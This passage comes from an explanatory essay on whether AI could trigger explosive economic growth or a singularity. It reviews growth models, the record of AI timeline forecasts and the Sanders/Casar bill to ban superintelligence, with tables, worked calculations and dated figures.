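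| Information technology's share of capital | Rises toward 100% | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |
| Productivity outside information technology, in case official figures miss gains | Rises | No broad rise |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share starts at roughly 40% and gains 0.47 points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 85 years, or around 2100. Nordhaus gives a margin of error of 20 years either way, and the draft's summary table puts the date 100 years away.

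Newer figures exist for three of the six indicators. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share of income in US private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120, even later than Nordhaus estimated. Employees' share of income also appears to be falling. The International Business Times reported in December that employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year may be the first below half since records began in 1929. That measure leaves out what the self-employed earn, so the other 50.4% is not all capital's share.

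Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, well below the level that an economic singularity requires. Productivity growth has not surged either. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

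The dates are less reliable than the indicators because they come from drawing a straight line through past data. This assumes that growth will not accelerate, but an economic singularity is an acceleration. Nordhaus's tests give good evidence that none had begun by 2014, and the newer figures suggest that none has begun since, but they are not much help in predicting when one might.

### The weak-links model

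Jones and Tonetti explain why very fast progress in computing might do so little for growth. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, all essential. A machine can replace a worker within a task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Unlimited software, for example, can't wire a house. The slowest tasks therefore limit output.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Let *a* be the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI improves, and suppose AI makes them *x* times as productive. If output starts at 1, it becomes

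1 / (*a*/*x* + (1 − *a*)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With *a* = 0.02 and unlimited productivity, *a*/*x* falls to zero and output is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. If the improved tasks make up half of the economy, output at most doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. Making that half ten times as productive raises output to 1.82, and any further productivity gains can add at most 0.18.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their estimates. If AI did a third of the economy's work with unlimited productivity, output would rise by about 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75.

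The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces do no other work. If AI took over half of the tasks and all the displaced workers moved to the other half, those tasks would have twice as many workers, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. Not all workers could retrain, so output would grow by a factor between two and four.

The historical evidence for weak links comes from a thought experiment in which US businesses automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. But they asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of what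 ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

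In the model, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. The strength of this feedback loop plays the same role as the exponent *p* in the earlier growth equation for self-improving machines, and growth explodes if the strength is above 1. It is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the historical case. If the measured rate of automation is slightly wrong, the true historical value could be above 1, although growth would still take many decades to become extreme.

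Charles Jones made the case for a wider audience in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's summary, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Weak links may also make AI dangerous sooner, because an attacker who breaks one link can damage the whole chain. For example, an AI system that excels only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made people much richer.

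Jones has since begun working with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September through the company's Anthropic Institute, presents three scenarios using an elasticity of 0.5, as in the example above. By 2030, AI makes GDP 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15% a year. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, so a model with weak links can still produce double-digit growth if automation is fast enough.

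### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for rich countries. They hold this view even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way.

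They first advise asking how much richer people will be on a given date and working out the growth rate from that. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice the recent US rate of about 2%. An economy growing by 16.6% a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Someone who finds 15% growth plausible may doubt that the economy could grow a hundredfold within a working life.

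Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits an explosion. They argue that it would take five conditions in practice:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend their savings on personal care, land or other things that AI can't make cheap, growth depends on those instead.
3. Somebody can afford the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
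4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

They say that all five must hold. The fifth may not be necessary for a burst of growth, because growth still reaches 15% in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, where faster research contributes very little. The first two are harder to do without, since both determine how much of the economy remains unautomated.

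Moll and Imas have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A year of 12% growth would not lose them the bet, even though they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

Many economists are more cautious still. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist expected economic growth of 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while the median AI expert expected 3.7% and 5.3%. The economists' reasons included trade wars, aging populations and the years it takes to build power plants and robot factories, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

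### The case for explosive growth

The same economics predicts explosive growth if no task needs people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this case in a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Today an economy that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines can do everything, including building machines, that limit disappears. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year to wear, and starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output. Its machines become 4% more productive each year. Investment adds 8% to the capital stock in the first year, so output grows by about 8 − 5 + 4 = 7%. After 18 years the machines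 are twice as productive, so investing the same 20% of output adds 16% to the capital stock, and output grows by 15%. Growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% after about 24 years and keeps rising. If machines also do the research, the 4% rate of improvement rises too, and output can reach infinity at a finite date.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, which would double it every two to three years (Foundation for American Innovation, *The limits to explosive growth*). They identify three forces that could produce such growth. An AI workforce can expand along with the capital that runs it, so the whole economy can scale up at once. It can also expand much faster than a human population, and rapid automation would add a large burst of output. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation,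 production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find that most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence isn't justified.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu also points out that growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that several poorer countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth is the weaker precedent, because those countries could copy existing technology. The earlier accelerations show that one era's growth rate does not reliably predict the next era's, but they took far longer than a decade or two.

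Some current forecasts go further than Erdil and Besiroglu do. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as suggesting 30% or more within a decade. In a post that Elon Musk endorsed, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Musk's own guess for 2027 was only that US growth would exceed 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026).

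### How many tasks stay with people, and for how long

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Different assumptions within similar models can account for most of that range. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024 that use the same formula. With Daron Acemoglu's inputs, the formula predicts that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. With Aghion and Simon Bunel's inputs, it predicts 0.7.

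The weak-links formula shows roughly what each camp has to believe. The table covers a hypothetical case in which AI reaches unlimited productivity in part of the economy over 15 years, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no other source of growth.

| Share of the economy automated | Output, if displaced workers stay idle | Growth per year | Output, if they all move to other tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
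| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% | 1.04 times | 0.3% |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.7% | 2.25 times | 5.6% |
| Half | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 36% |
| 95% | 20 times | 22% | 400 times | 49% |

Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the result when AI automates half of the economy and displaced workers stay idle. For growth to average 10% with those workers idle, AI would have to automate about three quarters of the economy. Going from 90% to 95% automation matters as much as going from zero to 50%, because each step halves the share that is not yet automated.

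Growth depends as much on how fast AI automates the economy as on the final share it automates. If AI automated half of the economy in five years instead of 15, growth would average 15% to 32% a year and then fall back. This helps explain why growth in the simulated economy of Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* may exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. In the weak-links formula, automating 30% of the economy raises output by at most 43%, but if that gain came within two years, the economy would grow by 20% a year.

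Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti on this point. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

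Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. A sufficiently capable robot could do the rewiring, but better machines would not replace athletes, because spectators pay to watch people. If even 5% of the economy stayed with people forever, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. But output would first rise twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, so a permanent weak link is no reason to expect slow growth in the next 20 years. The sceptics' case for slow growth in that period depends on how long it takes to automate the other 95%.

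### The latest US figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, Axios reported in November. The newer figure falls within Moll and Imas's range, but it is also consistent with an explosion having begun. It is weak evidence for either, because an annual rate of 4.3% means that output rose by about 1% in three months, and part of that increase came from spending on AI data centers and equipment, which adds to GDP even if the data centers are never used.

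Productivity is a better test of whether AI helps businesses produce more, and its growth of 2.1% over the year looks ordinary. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Bank of America put AI's visible effect on the economy at 0.1% and predicted that the eventual boom could be ten times as large. An effect that small is hard to detect when the first estimate of second-quarter growth, 1.5%, was off by 0.7 points. In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the country was still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

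The absence of explosive growth so far is only weak evidence against the prediction that it will come. According to one of the forecasts collected in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough behind them, when around half of businesses had adopted it. The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the economy of late 2026 looks much the same in the modest scenario as in the extreme one. In Jones and Tonetti's historical case, futures in which growth eventually explodes are indistinguishable for 75 years from those in which it fades.

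Their computer case would be much easier to recognize, because income per person would be growing by more than 6% a year by 2030, about three times the latest growth in output per hour.

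## Judging the dates that forecasters give

Del Monte's date (premise 5) depends on other people's forecasts. He expected the singularity "in the timeframe most experts predict", and Business Insider gave the average estimate as 2040 without naming any of the forecasters. To judge the date, a reader would need to know who those experts were and what they were predicting.

### Where 2040 came from

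*Future Studies can have great relevance to economics*, a blog post by The Economic Realms, credits Stuart Armstrong with a study of expert predictions that had a median of 2040. The most likely source of that figure is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), a talk he gave while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the talk, Armstrong used 2040 only as an example of a date someone might believe in, and warned that anyone who insists on a single year is calling all the other experts wrong. His own 80% range was 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112.

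The figure could also come from a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Across four groups, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Only 31% of the people they asked replied.

Both sources concern human-level AI, so the experts' 2040 estimate is not a date for the singularity Del Monte described. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is far below the combined intelligence of all humans. Del Monte later put about 15 years between these two levels, which would place his singularity in 2055 if human-level AI arrives in 2040.

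### What Armstrong and Sotala found

The talk's analysis comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the sample mixes different events. The median date also depends on which predictions are counted. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* gives a median in the 2030s for the whole collection and 2042 for predictions made since 2000.

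Experts' dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did a similar share of the non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, and that every AI date needed a much wider margin of error. They found little support for the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

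Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reran the comparison with four new groups. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

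The groups do differ, but this doesn't show that the experts are accurate. If two experts disagree by 50 years, at least one of them is badly wrong. Independently of the spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts because experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala particularly distrusted arguments that go straight from Moore's law to AI. Such arguments hold only if no new insight is needed, and insights are much harder to predict than steady engineering work, which is fairly predictable.

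Forecasters in 2026 get more feedback, because they can check their short-range forecasts against new models every few months. They still get no feedback on their forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive.

### Five checks for a forecast

1. Identify the event. "AI by 2040" could mean a machine that does most jobs, one that does AI research, or one that outthinks humanity.
2. Look for a probability. A year on its own could be the forecaster's 50% date or 90% date, and these may be decades apart.
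3. Score the forecaster on questions that have already resolved. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.
4. Compare successive versions of the forecast, and find out what new evidence moved the date.
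5. Ask what the forecaster gains if people believe the date.

The second check affects how much a missed date should count against someone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, points out that events come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance that AI will surpass the best researchers by the end of 2027, and Bob gives 20%. If it doesn't happen, someone who trusted them equally before should now favor Bob by two to one, because he gave that outcome 80% and Ann gave it 40%. If Ann had said 99% instead of 60%, the odds would be 80 to one.

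If forecasters benefit when people believe their date, that is a reason to check the forecast more carefully, but not to reject it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. An AI company benefits if investors believe such a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the claim testable and put its probability at about 6%. The definition was fairly clear in this case, and the disagreement was about the odds.

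Critics can have interests too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems now probably forecast as well as its best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed such claims because they compare new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. That objection is fair, even though Good Judgment sells human forecasts.

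### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2005 he has predicted the singularity by 2045. He defines human-level AI quite well. ZME Science quotes him as saying that by 2029 AI will match the most skilled humans in most fields, though a few abilities, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, may take some years longer. That exception makes the prediction harder to score, because a critic and a supporter could disagree for years about whether the missing abilities were only a few.

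Kurzweil and Del Monte both give 2045 as a date, but for different events. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. He estimated that machines would match humanity's combined capacity in the early 2030s, so they would reach Del Monte's threshold more than a decade before Kurzweil's singularity.

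Kurzweil's record depends on who scores it. In 2010 he judged that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they found roughly as many wrong as right. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of the predictions false. About half right is respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, but Kurzweil did clearly worse at 20 years using the same method. Kurzweil's book is also one of five case studies in Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

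His dates have hardly moved in two decades, which could count for or against him under the fourth check. Most researchers thought 2029 was far too early when he first named it, but by late 2026 some forecasters thought it was too late. He may have picked the right trend, but a date that doesn't change with the evidence is little help in judging how confident he should be.

### Surveys of AI researchers

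Surveys are a better guide to what "most experts" think, because the organizers choose whom to ask. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. A 2005 survey of 26 technologists had a median of 2085. Several small surveys between 2009 and 2012, mostly of people at conferences on general AI, had medians from 2035 to 2050. People at such conferences probably expect general AI sooner than other researchers do.

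Grace and colleagues later ran much larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AIMultiple, which collects such results, lists a median forecast of 2061 from the 2016 survey and 2047 from the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median was still about 2060 in 2022, so it fell by about 13 years in little more than a year, soon after ChatGPT came out.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. The 2047 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked the same researchers about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording.

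These medians also predate the models of 2026. Judging by them, it would have been misleading in 2016 to say that "most experts" supported the 2040 date. It would have been fairer to say so after 2023, though again only for machines that outperform individual workers.

### What superforecasters expected

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two, often about politics or economics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results from its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.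 On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the level of progress that occurred, and the experts had given it 21.4%.

If 2.3% were the right probability, a result like the Olympiad gold would happen about once in 43 tries. The two misses on mathematics are not independent, because the same advances in reasoning caused both. They still show that a strong record on other subjects didn't carry over to AI, and that the experts were also too cautious but did better.

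The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters were too cautious again in 2026. The institute asked them to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, made when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR posted a result of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

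AIMultiple gives the survey's dates as April 20 to May 11, so the forecast for December came true while people were still answering. METR had tested the model in March, so the forecasters had underestimated a system that already existed. A rise from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in eight months is one doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate. At the faster rate METR had measured for recent models, the year-end figure would have been nearly six hours.

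### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its AI dates. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast for AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the forecast as largely right but notes some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The praise comes from a co-author of the project's next scenario, so applying the third check also means finding a less friendly scorer. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo overestimated progress on a test of AI research engineering when answering a set of questions about 2025.

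The project's forecasts use three milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, in effect a superintelligence.

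| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |

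Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December dates are the representative results of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April the forecasters moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's had been late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the 2025 scenario.

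In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

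The update tries several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These results are less independent than they appear, because most start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic published about itself. The measured outcome had less than a 4% chance under the model, which is a reason to question the measurement as well as the model. METR's own range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and if the true figure is near 1.3, most of the reason for the revision disappears.

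The project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and an early date strengthens its case. But in December 2025 it published much later dates, even though they weakened that case, which is good evidence that it bases its dates on its models. Its forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so the forecast will not have failed if the project's campaign succeeds and the predicted events do not happen that year.

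### Sentinel, and forecasters with later dates

Other forecasters also revised their estimates. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had raised its estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

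Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks some people overreacted to METR's report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In the institute's spring survey, its superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people in all areas, and the experts' median was slightly later. They answered before METR's report on Anthropic, so some would probably give earlier dates now, but only a very large revision would move the median from 2047 to near 2027.

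### Have the doubters been too slow?

The record since 2022 mostly supports people who extended the trends. Superforecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, the institute's panel underestimated time horizons, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later shortly before new evidence pointed to earlier ones. Cotra's forecast was too low even though it extended the time-horizon trend. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews Cotra's January bet that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the bet looked wrong, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous than Cotra had first thought.

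Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as Kokotajlo did for AI research engineering and a colleague did for a popular programming benchmark in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its dates later because progress had not been unusually fast. Most of the recent underestimates concern mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers, so they count as one surprise rather than many.

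So the lesson holds for the next year or two of measured ability in those fields, and anyone who forecasts a slowdown there should say what will cause it. The lesson does not show that extrapolators will be right about work that is hard to check, or about a date in the 2040s. Some of the people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection who expected AI within a generation also believed they were following a trend.

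### What moving dates say about the margin of error

A forecaster should change a date when evidence changes, so revisions are not a fault in themselves. But someone who expects large revisions must already be very uncertain. Statisticians express this as

variance of the date now = average variance after new evidence + variance of the revised mean date.

If new evidence typically moves a forecaster's mean date by three years, the standard deviation of today's forecast, a measure of its typical error, must be at least three years. The forecast's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the variance of the shift in the mean plus the average variance that remains after the evidence arrives, and neither term can be negative.

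The AI Futures Project's dates moved back by about four years, forward by about one and a half and then forward by about three, within 19 months. The squares of these moves add up to 27.25, whose square root is 5.2. If one should have expected revisions of that size in April 2025, the typical error in a date given then was at least five years. The calculation is rough, because the moves are for different milestones and are changes in medians, not means. But even an error half that size would make the month in "July 2034" meaningless.

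The possible error in a forecast of 2027 is also lopsided, because the event can hardly come more than a year early but could come decades late. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the middle of 2027, 25% to 2030 and 15% to 2040. The median is 2027, while the mean is 2030. Someone planning for the future needs the whole distribution, because 2027 is the most likely year but there is still a 40% chance that the event comes in 2030 or later.

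### Why a good short-range record is not enough

The institute's 2026 survey shows that checking a short-range forecast may reveal little about whether to trust a longer one. Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on the 80% time horizon for the end of that year, and the public's figure was only half an hour lower. Yet superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

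Short-range questions mostly test whether a forecaster knows the current trend. A date for superintelligence also depends on where the threshold lies, whether research becomes harder, and whether governments or shortages of money or chips slow progress. A forecaster can be right about every model released in the next year and still be wrong about all of these. Kokotajlo forecast 2021 to 2025 well, but the project's next dates still moved by years.

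Luck is another problem when many people forecast. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 will get all five right, and newspapers will be most interested in those 31. Asking more questions soon shows who was lucky, and forecasters can now collect dozens of results a year on benchmarks and model releases. But a forecast for a date two decades away gives only one result, which comes too late for anyone to need the forecast.

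## Working out what a legal cap would change

Del Monte said the singularity would come "if that continues", meaning if legislators kept leaving machine intelligence without a limit. The missing law matters only if some possible law could change the outcome. Machine intelligence stops rising at the first limit it meets, so the level it reaches is

level = min(*law*, *cost*, *physics*, *choice*).

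Each term is the highest level that one kind of limit allows, and "choice" stands for developers' own decisions to stop. Without a legal cap, the first term is infinite and has no effect.

Suppose a singularity requires machine intelligence to reach level 100. If money runs out at level 60, there will be no singularity, with or without a legal cap at 80. If all the other limits are at 150 or above, a legal cap prevents the singularity if it is set at 80, but not if it is set at 120. The lack of a legal limit therefore determines whether a singularity happens only if cost, physics and choice would all let machines reach the threshold, and legislators could set a cap below it and enforce it wherever capable developers work.

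METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, so a law could plausibly be the first limit the company meets. Legislators could cap training compute, tested capability, hardware or the pace of development, and there is a current proposal for each.

### A pause on training above 10^25 operations

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence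 would adjust that figure every year.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Taken literally, the rule on fine-tuning would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault.

The pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Its length would therefore depend on the administration, which could rush out the rules to shorten it or leave posts empty to prolong it. After the pause, the compute cap would turn into a licensing system. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence'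 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The penalties are far heavier than those in any current frontier AI law. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which is forced and permanent dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

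Officials can check a compute limit fairly easily. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the running time. It is less clear where to set the limit. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times as high, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

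Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are in committee. The Associated Press reported that they face long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). They will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to put the ban and the pause at the top of their agenda from the first day.

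### A ban on superintelligence

The permanent ban limits what a model can do, so it needs a definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors have already changed theirs. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, the definition covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A machine that equals a competent professional at everything, but does not exceed one, would be banned under the first definition but not the second.

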